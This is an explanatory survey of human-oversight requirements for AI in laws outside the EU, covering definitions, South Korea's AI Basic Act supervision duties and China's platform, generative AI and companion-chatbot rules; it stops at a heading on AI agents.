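# Human oversight and control provisions in AI laws outside the European Union

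## What laws mean when they require human oversight

Human oversight, as a legal requirement for artificial intelligence (AI), is any arrangement that gives a person the task or the power to watch, approve, change, stop or review what an AI system does. The European Union requires it in its AI Act. Governments elsewhere have taken up the idea in statutes, ministerial rules and non-binding advice, and in a few bills that never passed. The wording is similar, but the obligations can be very different. For example, one country requires a company to have someone watch a system for faults, while another gives a person who has been refused a bank loan the right to have an employee look at the application again.

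Researchers tend to define human oversight more narrowly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, limits it to human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Green's definition excludes the work of an engineer who builds a stop button, and Gaube and colleagues' definition does not easily cover an appeal that happens only if somebody complains. Legislators have used both stop buttons and appeals of this kind, so a comparison of laws needs a wider definition.

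### One benefit claim

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main welfare payment for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and the government paid 1.4 million of these in 2024/25, worth about £0.8 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, describes a machine-learning model, trained on the outcomes of earlier advances, that estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. Requests that score above a threshold go to staff for review, as the barristers' magazine *Counsel* explains. An employee reviews the available information and approves or declines the request without seeing the score or knowing that the model selected the case. The department also mixes in requests from a control group as a further guard against bias. A claimant who is refused can appeal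 in the ordinary way or ask again.

A law could place a human at several points in this process. It could require the engineers to build in a way to suspend the model, or require a manager to approve the threshold before launch. It could forbid any refusal until an employee has decided the case. It could require a supervisor to review the results across thousands of requests and to retrain the model, or switch it off, if it treats some group unfairly. Or it could leave the process unchanged and give the claimant the right to have a person reconsider the decision afterwards.

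The form of oversight a law requires affects which problems people notice and correct. An employee reviewing a single case can correct the decision for that claimant but will not notice that the model flags too many people from the same town. A supervisor reading monthly statistics may notice that pattern but not know that a particular family has rent due in a few days. An appeal helps the person who files it but may not help others affected by the same error.

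It is unclear whether a human makes every payment decision. The department states that people do and that there is no automated decision-making. But it also compares waiting times for flagged requests with those for requests "approved automatically" (the median difference is one day). Probably an employee decides every request that the model flags, while a request that no fraud check flags is approved without anyone looking at it. If so, a law that covers only refusals would apply only to decisions made by a human, while a law that covers all decisions would also apply to approvals that no human made.

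### Four questions to ask of any provision

Four questions separate one oversight provision from another:

1. Who carries the duty, or holds the right?
2. When does the human act: at the design stage, before the decision, while the system runs, or after a complaint?
3. What may the human do: approve, override, stop or reconsider?
4. What triggers the rule?

Duties fall on the operator, meaning the firm or public body that provides an AI system or uses it on others. An operator may be a developer, which builds the system or supplies it to others (the AI Act calls this a "provider"), a deployer, which uses the system to provide a service or make decisions about people, or both. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, reports no outside supplier for its model, so it is both. When the developer and deployer are separate, a law has to divide the work between them, because the developer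 can build a stop control into the product but only the deployer can assign a trained person to oversee the system.

In *Human rights in the loop*, a commentary on a British parliamentary committee's report about AI, Crick (2026) argues that oversight must include the people affected by a decision as well as the operator. This gives two basic conceptions of oversight. *Operator control* is the operator's duty to supervise the system and be able to intervene, whether or not anyone complains. A *contest right* is an affected person's right to challenge a decision and have a human review it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) draw much the same distinction between governing whole systems in advance and giving individuals a right modelled on due process.

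EU law offers an example of each conception, and other countries borrow from these examples or reject them. The EU's AI Act, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

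Lawyers dispute whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a right, although it looks like a pure case of one. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* that it can be read as a prohibition or as a right of the individual. If it is a prohibition, an operator must keep a person in the decision from the start, unless an exception applies. If it is a right, the operator may automate until somebody objects.

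Writers on AI often distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test, which is whether the system would produce its decision if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is a gate. If it would, but the human could have prevented or changed the result, the human is a switch. For example, a benefits official who must sign off each refusal before it goes out is a gate, even if the official pays little attention. If refusals go out at five o'clock unless the official objects, the official is a switch, and doing nothing changes the claimants' legal position. Baum and Laux class the oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a switch, and note that many lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate.

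Human oversight can occur at different times. A person may watch live and step in at once, read the logs each week and adjust the system for next time, or set limits in advance on what it may do. The important difference is whether the person can act before a decision takes effect, not how much time has passed. If an office holds a week's decisions until they are reviewed, the reviewer can still protect the people concerned, but if the decisions took effect on Monday, a review on Friday can only improve later ones. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. A human can control the emergency braking only by setting its sensitivity beforehand.

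Review after a complaint does not fit neatly into any of these kinds of oversight, because it comes too late to stop the decision from taking effect but, unlike the weekly reading of logs, reopens that decision.

The power to approve or override usually applies to a single output, while the power to stop may apply to the entire system. Gaube and colleagues assign these powers to different people. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many scans and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patients' reports. A law that mentions only "a human" doesn't specify which of these people must have the power. Legislators can also give control to the user instead of the operator's staff.

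A person can also hold a legal power without being able to use it. The British committee that Crick discusses concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and wanted reviewers to have the information and independence to reach their own view. Crick adds that they need permission and time to act on that view. Many laws now express this by requiring *meaningful human involvement*, which is participation by a person who understands the output, considers it and has authority to decide otherwise. Green surveyed official documents that demanded "meaningful" oversight and found that none defined the word precisely, although they pointed to roughly these elements.

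Some laws list the uses of AI that trigger their oversight requirements. South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, translated into English by the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025), covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in any of ten named areas. More areas can be added. The current ones include drinking water, loan assessments and decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility checks. Other countries use the term "high-risk", and each has its own list. A model that scores benefit claims could well fall under the Korean law, and having an employee at the end of the process would not by itself exempt it.

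Other laws apply based on the degree of automation. They cover a *solely automated decision*, one in which no human takes a real part, but differ on how much human involvement takes a decision out of that category. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let an operator avoid the law by having someone click "confirm", and Green warns that such laws may reward this. The UK's data-protection regulator has partly closed the loophole with guidance, quoted by Green, that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human "rubber-stamped" it. The EU's highest court went further, Baum and Laux report, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be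 an automated decision.

The British benefits model is a hard case under this test. An employee who never sees the score decides each flagged claim, which is better protection against rubber-stamping than most systems offer, but the model still determines which claimants face the extra scrutiny.

A law can also tie the human's role to an assessed level of impact, or wait until the affected person makes a request.

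### Six forms of oversight

The answers to the four questions tend to come in bundles. Six recur outside the European Union, here with one country for each.

| Form | Who | When | What the human may do | Trigger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of the system | Operator has a duty | While the system runs | Monitor and intervene | Listed high-impact use | South Korea |
| Intervention and user switches | Operator must provide the means; users may use some of them | While the system runs | Change results by hand; turn the function off | Type of online service | China |
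| Decision reserved to a professional | Operator must leave the decision to a licensed person | Before the decision | Approve or refuse | Type of decision, such as a refusal of medical care | United States |
| Involvement graded by impact | Public body has a duty | Mostly before the decision | Make the final decision at higher levels | Assessed level of impact | Canada |
| Review on request | Affected person has a right | After the decision | Reconsider | Significant automated decision, then a request | United Kingdom |
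| Guidance | Operator receives advice | Any stage | Any of the above | Operator's choice to follow it | Japan |

These categories overlap. South Korea's duty of "human management and supervision", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) translates it, is listed with duties to plan for explaining results and to protect users. China gives powers to both company staff and users in a single instrument. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 11 requires platforms to have mechanisms for manual intervention, which let staff change what people see. Article 17 requires platforms to give users a way to avoid personal targeting or a convenient option to switch recommendations off. Guidance differs in kind from the other five categories because it is defined by its legal force rather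 than the human's role.

### Binding rules, guidance and bills

A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. A *regulation* is a rule that a ministry or agency makes under powers the law gives it, and it is as binding as a statute. *Guidance* is official advice that carries no penalty of its own, though a regulator may use it when judging whether an operator has met a binding duty. A *bill* is a proposed statute and binds nobody until it passes. Governments can also bind themselves by internal directive. Canada's directive for federal agencies, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, required a human to make the final decision wherever the likely impact was "high" or "very high".

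These differences matter because near-identical sentences about human control appear in all of these instruments. Four government bodies jointly issued China's recommendation rules as a regulation, so a breach can carry a fine, which the same wording in a guideline would not. A platform that denies users the option to turn off recommendations faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the fault or the breach is grave, unless another law sets a different penalty.

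South Korea's rules have several layers. The statute took effect on 22 January 2026. Below it, the science ministry planned a notice that turns the statute's duties into concrete tasks, and below that, guidelines with checklists and examples. At the drafting stage, the law firm Baker Botts described the guidelines as non-binding but meant to shape how companies comply. The ministry is also generally holding back fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. A Korean operator can therefore have a legal duty today but run little risk of a penalty for neglecting it. In the EU, by contrast, Article 14 is law but applies only from 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

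Laws that don't mention AI can also restrict its use. A think tank and a campaign group challenged the automated vetting system for a social relief grant in South Africa, and the High Court held that the system was unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case in August 2026, when the legal scholar Mark Gaffley discussed the ruling in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

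Green's survey of 41 documents on government algorithms from around the world suggests that governments asked most of human reviewers in the documents that were hardest to enforce. The survey sorted the documents by their central demand. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, which Green ranks as the least stringent approach, and all twenty were statutes or bills. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, the most stringent approach, and five of those were guidance. The other fourteen stressed human discretion, and ten of them concerned American tools for scoring criminal defendants or screening reports of child neglect. The count is several years old and combines bills with enacted laws, so it overstates how much was binding even then.

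## South Korea: a duty on operators to supervise high-impact AI

South Korea's framework act on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, makes human oversight a continuing duty of the operator. Since 22 January 2026, a company has had to determine whether its AI is high-impact before offering it in a product or service. If it is, Article 34 requires the company to adopt a risk-management plan and a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, provide "human management and supervision" of the AI, and keep records of all these measures. The Act does not define supervision. A decree, a ministry notice and a guideline provide the details, each more specific and less binding than the one before.

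### Deciding whether a system is high-impact

Article 2 of the Act lists ten areas of use. In CSET's translation they are:

- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments"
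- the main operations of transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school

The list covers uses of AI, so a company's industry makes no difference. A car parts manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI comes under the entry on employment, as the lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains in the newspaper column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026). Lee adds that the words "such as" leave the entry open, and that promotions and insurance underwriting could fall under it. Companies find the list hard to apply. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that at a seminar in November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won named insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring as unclear cases.

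A system in a listed area counts as high-impact AI only if it can also have the serious effects that the Act's definition requires. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) described this two-step test in the ministry's draft guideline, and the final guideline keeps it. According to the 정 column, the second step depends on the scope, severity and frequency of the risk, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much people really take part in the decision. Software that scores and ranks job applicants would probably count, because the ranking in effect decides who is rejected, but software that corrects spelling in their applications would not.

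Under Article 33, the company itself assesses whether its system is high-impact before it offers the product or service. It may then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, to confirm its conclusion. The ministry expects the company to have reached its own view first, and according to the column, a reply takes long enough to affect a launch date. A free help desk gives advice but doesn't decide whether a system is high-impact. Lee recommends keeping a written record even when the company concludes that its system isn't high-impact, since without one it can't prove that it did the assessment.

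### How a human reviewer can take a system out of the law

The last factor in the second step, human involvement, makes the law partly circular. It is one of the safeguards that Article 34 requires for high-impact AI, but it is also a reason to conclude that a system is not high-impact.

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, but an experienced loan officer reads every file and often departs from the score. The lender could reasonably conclude that the model only assists the officer and is not high-impact. Article 34 then wouldn't require the lender to supervise or inspect the model or train anyone. A year later the officer leaves, and the replacement has to clear eighty files a day and mostly accepts the score. Article 34 didn't require the lender to keep the first officer or find a similar replacement, even though that officer's review was the reason the article didn't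 apply.

It is still sensible to consider human involvement, because a model that gives one input to a careful decision-maker is less dangerous than the same model deciding alone, and a law that ignored this would burden many harmless tools. The weakness is that Article 33 calls for an assessment before the product is offered, when the company can describe how it intends people to use the score but can't yet know how they will use it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, may set in later.

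Much therefore depends on what counts as real involvement. In the 정 column, Lee argues that if an employee just copies out the AI's ranking, a human name in the approval box will hardly show that the AI's influence was minor. A screen with only an approve button may even count against the company, as a record that the involvement was a formality. This is a practising lawyer's reading of the guideline, and it seems right, since the factor concerns how far people really take part. Kang raised a harder, intermediate case, in which an employee consults the score and then decides. That case requires finding out how much the score influenced the result, and Kang wants the ministry to set clearer criteria for doing so.

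### What supervision involves

The Ministry of Science and ICT's final guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, quotes and explains the rules at each level.

| Level | Legal force | What it adds on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Act, Article 34 | Statute | A duty of human management and supervision |
| Enforcement Decree, Article 27 | Binding regulation | Publish the supervisor's name and contact details; keep evidence for five years |
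| Ministry notice, Article 7 | The ministry may recommend that operators follow it | Criteria and means for intervening; inspections; training |
| Guideline, section 3.4 | Non-binding | Explanations, examples and questions for self-checks |

Article 7 of the notice contains most of the detailed requirements. During development, the operator must set the criteria for human intervention and provide a way, such as an emergency stop, for a person to halt the AI immediately or change how it operates. Once the AI is in use, the operator must plan regular inspections for errors and declining performance, and provide training so that people understand what the AI can and can't do.

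These requirements are a little lighter than some accounts of the law suggest. Baker Botts, summarising the drafts of September 2025, wrote that operators would have to deploy "interruption and rollback mechanisms". The final Article 7 keeps interruption but does not mention rollback (a return to an earlier version or state). The nearest equivalent is a self-check question in the guideline about whether a person can control and restore the system after a problem such as an attack or a drop in performance. The guideline also treats the emergency stop less strictly than the notice does, describing it as something operators can consider.

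Under the guideline, the developer should design the system so that a person can recognise when it is behaving abnormally or departing from its purpose. For example, the system could raise an alert and ask for human approval once a value passes a set threshold. The deployer needs the authority and tools to pause the system or change its behaviour, and should be able to consult logs to find out what went wrong. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants might build in an alert for when one group's scores fall sharply, and its client might give a named manager the power to switch the ranking off quickly.

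General-purpose systems such as large language models have no single purpose against which to judge deviations, so the ministry suggests starting with a broad criterion, such as harm to people and society, then listing specific problems like hate speech or illegal information. Companies that build on an open-source model often can't inspect its internal workings, so the guideline advises them to intervene based on abnormal outputs and to have people check inputs and outputs.

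The operator chooses between constant and exceptional intervention according to the risk, and need not have someone watch the system around the clock. It also need not hire AI safety specialists, because existing staff can take on the role alongside their other work. The ministry's main concern is that somebody has clear authority to step in at once when something goes wrong, and clear criteria for doing so. One of its examples is the part of Britain's National Health Service that processes about 54 million paper prescriptions a month, along with other documents. Software extracts the text, and human reviewers check only the documents for which the software's confidence is low.

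Article 7 also does not require a person to approve each decision. A company could let a system reject job applicants automatically and still comply, as long as someone inspects the system, understands it and can stop it. The guideline partly makes up for this under the heading of user protection, where it calls on deployers to set up a procedure for users to object or ask for an explanation. The company might respond by having a human expert re-examine the decision, or by explaining it from the AI's logs, which is not a human review.

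The deployer must supervise the system even when the developer has met its own duties. Under Article 27 of the decree, a deployer that buys a system and doesn't significantly change its function can rely on the developer's risk management, explanation plan and user protection to be deemed compliant in those areas. Human supervision is excluded, which makes sense because a stop button is useless unless somebody at the deployer has permission to press it. But the deployer may need the developer's help to understand the system, and while it can ask for the necessary material, the developer only has to try to cooperate.

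A deployer that significantly changes the system can no longer rely on deemed compliance. A company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system is a developer under the law and has a developer's duties.

The most concrete requirement, and an unusual one, is that the operator name a supervisor. The operator must post the person's name and contact details on its website or at its premises, along with the main points of its other plans, and may leave out only trade secrets. This gives outsiders someone to contact, but it doesn't guarantee that the person has any power inside the company.

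The notice is also less binding than its wording suggests. Article 7 lists what operators "must" do, but Article 34 of the Act lets the ministry set out the details of the measures in a notice and *recommend* that operators follow them. On a strict reading, operators are only required to have some kind of supervision, publish who is responsible and keep the evidence for five years. An operator that supervised its AI in some other serious way would therefore have a good argument that it had complied, though one that ignored the notice entirely would struggle to prove that it supervised anything.

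### Penalties and the grace period

The sanction for breaching Articles 33 to 35 is a corrective order, according to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). The Act allows a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) on three grounds, according to an article published by Chambers (2025): failing to tell users in advance about the AI, failing to appoint a local representative where a foreign company needs one, and disobeying a corrective order. A company that breaches Article 34 by having nobody supervise a high-impact system can therefore be fined for this only if it disobeys a corrective order, whereas a company that hides its use of such a system from users can be fined immediately.

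Even corrective orders are unlikely for now. Shin & Kim report that the ministry's grace period of at least a year covers them and investigations as well as fines, and that its exceptions include human rights violations.

The guidelines may change around the earliest date the grace period can end. Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that the ministry has begun revising its guidelines on which systems are high-impact and what their operators must do. To reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport, it aims to publish the revision in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. If the revision is delayed and the grace period is not extended, companies could face investigations under guidelines that the ministry is about to replace.

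### Whether a bank is an operator at all

Hospitals, employers and banks make many of the decisions on the Article 2 list, but it is unclear whether Article 34 applies to them. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, and a deployer as someone who uses a developer's AI to provide an AI product or service. Anyone who only receives an AI product or service is a "user" and has no duties.

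At the seminar that 김 reported, Kang discussed a bank that builds its own model to assess loans. The bank might argue that it is neither a developer nor a deployer, because it uses the model only internally, provides customers with loans rather than AI, and doesn't use a developer's AI. If so, it would also escape the duty to tell applicants about the AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about the model is unlikely to challenge it. Kang did not endorse the argument, but wants the law clarified so that nobody can make it.

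Civil society groups had found a similar gap a year earlier. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported their complaint that the draft decree and notices treated hospitals, companies and banks as mere users when they used AI for diagnosis, hiring and loans. If both readings are right, nobody would have to supervise a model that a bank built itself, and only the vendor would have to supervise one that the bank bought, even though the vendor doesn't see the bank's decisions.

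Other lawyers read the Act more broadly. Shin & Kim, for example, class a company that develops generative AI and provides loan-screening services as both a developer and a deployer of high-impact AI. That may not settle Kang's case, because a "loan-screening service" could be a product that a technology firm sells to banks. Lee's car-parts manufacturer is a closer example, because it uses AI only to choose its own staff and Lee still treats it as covered. The broader reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since it would be odd to list loan assessments as high-impact but leave out the lenders. But the word "provide" gives the narrow reading some support, and the ministry would do well to settle the point before it starts issuing orders.

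### Objections from industry and civil society

Industry has its own objections to the definitions. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, complained that the term "AI business operator" is too broad and inconsistently applied in the law. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build systems from those of companies that integrate them into services, and to reserve the word "user" for the person who finally receives the product. The last change would reclassify some companies from users to deployers, which is roughly what the civil society groups want too. It would also suit developers, because more companies would share the duties.

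A different criticism is that process-based duties, such as the high-impact designation, add more administrative burden than real accountability. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), a think-tank report that praises the Act's support for industry, makes this argument. The supervision rules partly support it, since their only clearly binding parts require operators to publish a name and keep a file for five years. One could respond by dropping the duty or by making Article 7 of the notice binding, and the criticism alone does not show which is better. The ministry did neither. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties and said it would keep the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

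Civil society groups consider the regime too narrow. According to Lee, they objected that the draft decree added no areas to the ten, and that the guidelines generally left out surveillance technology unless it directly threatened life or physical safety. In 2025, for example, Hyundai Steel put robotic patrol dogs into its Dangjin plant. Critics called them a tool for watching workers, but the system would probably not have counted as high-impact. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the Act, unlike the EU's, prohibits no use of AI. Even uses that the EU bans outright are therefore subject to supervision at most under the Korean Act.

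Article 7 leaves operators to work out when a person should check the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the November seminar that a check after the agent has finished may come too late to prevent harm, while approval at every step defeats the purpose of delegating. Jeong wants rules that separate the actions a person must confirm beforehand from those the agent may take alone. Jeong also thinks the Act deals too little with compensation for people who are harmed, and wants an assessment of the costs before legislators add anything.

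### The right to refuse a fully automated decision

A separate statute, the Personal Information Protection Act, lets a person refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it (Article 37-2, in force since 15 March 2024). The law firm Hwawoo's briefing *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고* describes how the data-protection regulator proposed to apply this right in a draft standard of May 2024.

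Under the draft, an organisation that receives a refusal must either stop applying the decision and tell the person it has done so, or process the case again with human involvement and report the new result. A person can also ask for a review, and the organisation must then consider their view, correct or add data where needed, and reply. It may turn down any of these requests if it has a legitimate reason, after weighing the person's disadvantage against its own interests and those of others.

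Unlike Article 34 of the AI Basic Act, this is a right to contest, so it depends on somebody using it. The maximum fine for infringing the right is 30 million won, the same as under the AI Basic Act, but an organisation can be fined even if it has not disobeyed an order.

The two laws also share a weakness. Under the draft standard, a decision is fully automated only if no person with proper authority took a real and meaningful part in it. The loan officer's involvement, which helps a lender argue that its model is not high-impact, therefore also takes the lender's decisions outside Article 37-2. That may be acceptable if the officer truly judges each case. If the officer has come to approve whatever the model recommends, both laws should apply, but the lender makes the first assessment under each, and a rejected applicant cannot easily find out how the officer works.

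## China's binding rules: manual intervention by platforms and off switches for users

Chinese regulators have written separate rules for each kind of AI service as it became popular: recommendation feeds in 2022, synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and companion chatbots in 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, led all four. The rules require companies to be able to change or stop what their systems produce, sometimes by hand, and give users a few ways to switch a service off or complain about it. China has no general AI statute like South Korea's, but its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 adds a right to refuse certain automated decisions.

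### What manual intervention is for

The algorithmic recommendation provisions, in force since March 2022, cover feeds, rankings, search results and the software that assigns work to drivers and couriers. In DigiChina's translation, the sentence in Article 11 that requires manual intervention and user choice also requires platforms to give prominence to content that fits "mainstream value orientations", roughly the values the Communist Party promotes. Another English version, by the law firm Sidley (2022), lists where this content should appear, including the first screen of the homepage, hot searches and pop-up windows.

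Article 11 covers two different reasons for a platform's staff to intervene. Suppose a video app's list of trending clips has a dangerous stunt in second place and footage of a local protest in third. An editor might remove the stunt because children are copying it. The editor might also replace the protest footage with a report on the wheat harvest, even though the protest footage really was the third most watched clip. South Korea treats human intervention as a remedy for a system that malfunctions or causes harm, while China also uses it to decide what the public sees.

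Article 14 prohibits platforms from using algorithms to manipulate rankings or control hot searches to influence public opinion or evade supervision. A platform that buried criticism of its own business would break this rule. But required interference, such as replacing protest footage, also influences public opinion. The provisions contain no neutral test for separating it from the forbidden kind, so in practice regulators decide which is which.

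Article 8 is closer to the Korean duty. It requires platforms to review their algorithms, data and results regularly, and it bars models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. It doesn't specify who must carry out the review or who must be able to stop the system. Platforms that breach Article 8 can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about US$15,000) under the provisions. The provisions set no fine for breaching Article 11, so regulators must punish a breach under another law or rule.

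### What a viewer can switch off

Article 17 requires platforms to offer either a feed without personal targeting or an off switch, and the platform chooses which. If a user turns recommendations off, the platform must stop them immediately. Users can also delete the tags that the platform uses to target them. For example, a viewer tired of weight-loss videos could delete the weight-loss tag and keep the rest of the feed.

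Article 17 doesn't specify what the app should show after a viewer turns recommendations off. It could show the newest clips, or whatever its editors have picked. Nothing in the article lets the viewer remove the items that staff manually place on the first screen under Article 11.

When the provisions took effect, a Chinese commentary translated by the think tank CSIS praised the switch as a global precedent but discussed how hard the rules would be to put into practice. One likely difficulty is that companies have little reason to make the switch easy to find, because a feed without personal recommendations is usually less absorbing.

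A user who thinks the off switch doesn't work can complain to the platform. Article 22 requires platforms to provide a convenient channel for appeals and complaints, state the procedure and deadline, and report the outcome. But each platform sets its own deadline, and the article doesn't require a person to handle the complaint.

### What a delivery rider can demand

An off switch doesn't help a delivery rider, who gets no orders without the dispatch algorithm. A food-delivery platform might allow 28 minutes for a trip that takes 35, deduct pay for lateness, and automatically suspend the rider's account after several late deliveries.

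The rider's best argument against the time limit is Article 20 of the recommendation provisions, which requires platforms that assign work to protect workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that allocate orders, calculate pay, set hours and impose penalties. Guidance that the market regulator and six other bodies issued in July 2021 advises platforms not to set targets with the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Both address how the platform designs its system, but neither gives the rider a right to have somebody recalculate the 28-minute limit.

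The rider has a stronger claim against the suspension. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Losing the account probably qualifies, since it ends the rider's income. The rider makes the demand to whichever organisation decides how to use the personal data, which is normally the platform but could be a local contractor that hired the rider and imposed the penalty. An organisation that rejects the request must give reasons, and the rider can then sue.

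Article 24 doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. Unlike South Korea's draft standard, the Chinese statute doesn't mention human review. The most sensible reading is that a person must then decide. But a platform could argue that the decision was never solely automated because an employee had confirmed the suspension, and Article 24 sets no minimum for what that employee must have done.

The same article reinforces the viewer's off switch. Companies that use automated decisions for marketing or to push information must offer an option that isn't based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. Serious breaches of the statute can carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far more than the fine in the recommendation provisions.

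The rider could also complain to the authorities. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note in their *Translation* of the recommendation provisions that the final version added other agencies alongside the CAC as enforcers. But the labour ministry is not one of the four bodies that issued it, even though Article 20 is about working conditions.

### Checking what AI generates

The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video, including deepfakes. Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs by technical or manual means, so an automatic filter can satisfy the duty, and a provider needs human reviewers only where the filter isn't good enough. A provider that finds unlawful content must deal with it, keep records and report it to the authorities.

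The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply only to services offered to the public in China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through steps such as training the model further, and report to the authorities. The CAC's April 2023 draft had given providers three months to stop the model from generating the same content again, but the final text sets no deadline.

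Retraining can protect every later user, unlike the rider's individual challenge. But as worded, Article 14 applies to unlawful content. A chatbot's invented drug dosage doesn't clearly trigger the duty, though it may do more harm than a banned political slogan, which does. For errors not covered by Article 14, users depend on a more general requirement to improve accuracy and on the complaint channel that Article 15 requires.

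### Companion chatbots and the human takeover

The CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like interactive AI came closest to requiring a human in a live conversation. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, an employee would have had to take over the conversation, and the company would have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) calls the takeover striking and logistically complicated. It also reports the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

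The final measures, issued on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, drop the takeover. Article 13, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, instead requires the provider to intervene with "necessary measures", such as offering help, and to contact the guardian or emergency contact promptly. These duties apply when a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening state, or when the user faces or has suffered a serious financial loss. For milder distress, the system itself must generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help.

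Daum's objection may have persuaded the regulators, but cost probably mattered too, since a service with millions of users would need trained staff at all hours. The final text also relaxed a costly rule on training models with users' conversations, as Singer and Sheehan had expected. A company could now plausibly comply with software that detects the crisis, displays a helpline number and sends an automatic message to the contact. The first person involved might therefore be a relative, such as the user's mother. That could save a life, but Article 13 contains no express exception for a user who is in danger from that relative.

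The draft applied the right to leave only to "emotional companionship" services, a term it did not define. Article 19 of the final measures applies it to every service the measures cover. When a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly, and the provider may not hold the user back by continuing the conversation, for example by having a virtual partner keep asking the user to stay for five more minutes.

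The measures cover only services that imitate a human personality and provide *ongoing emotional interaction*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the services they exclude where there is no such interaction, among them customer service and work assistants. A general chatbot that someone consults every night about a divorce is harder to classify. Singer and Sheehan describe a test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which a dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria:

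- the system is actively recognising the user's emotions
- the results affect its replies
- it shows a "structured empathetic style"

This would regulate the behaviour instead of the product, so the rules could apply to the same chatbot in one conversation but not in the next.

The draft set no fines. The final text allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if a breach endangers life or health and causes actual harm, unless another law sets the penalty. The power to order a large company to stop providing the service is a much greater threat to it than these fines. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they identify and respond to users in crisis.

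### AI agents

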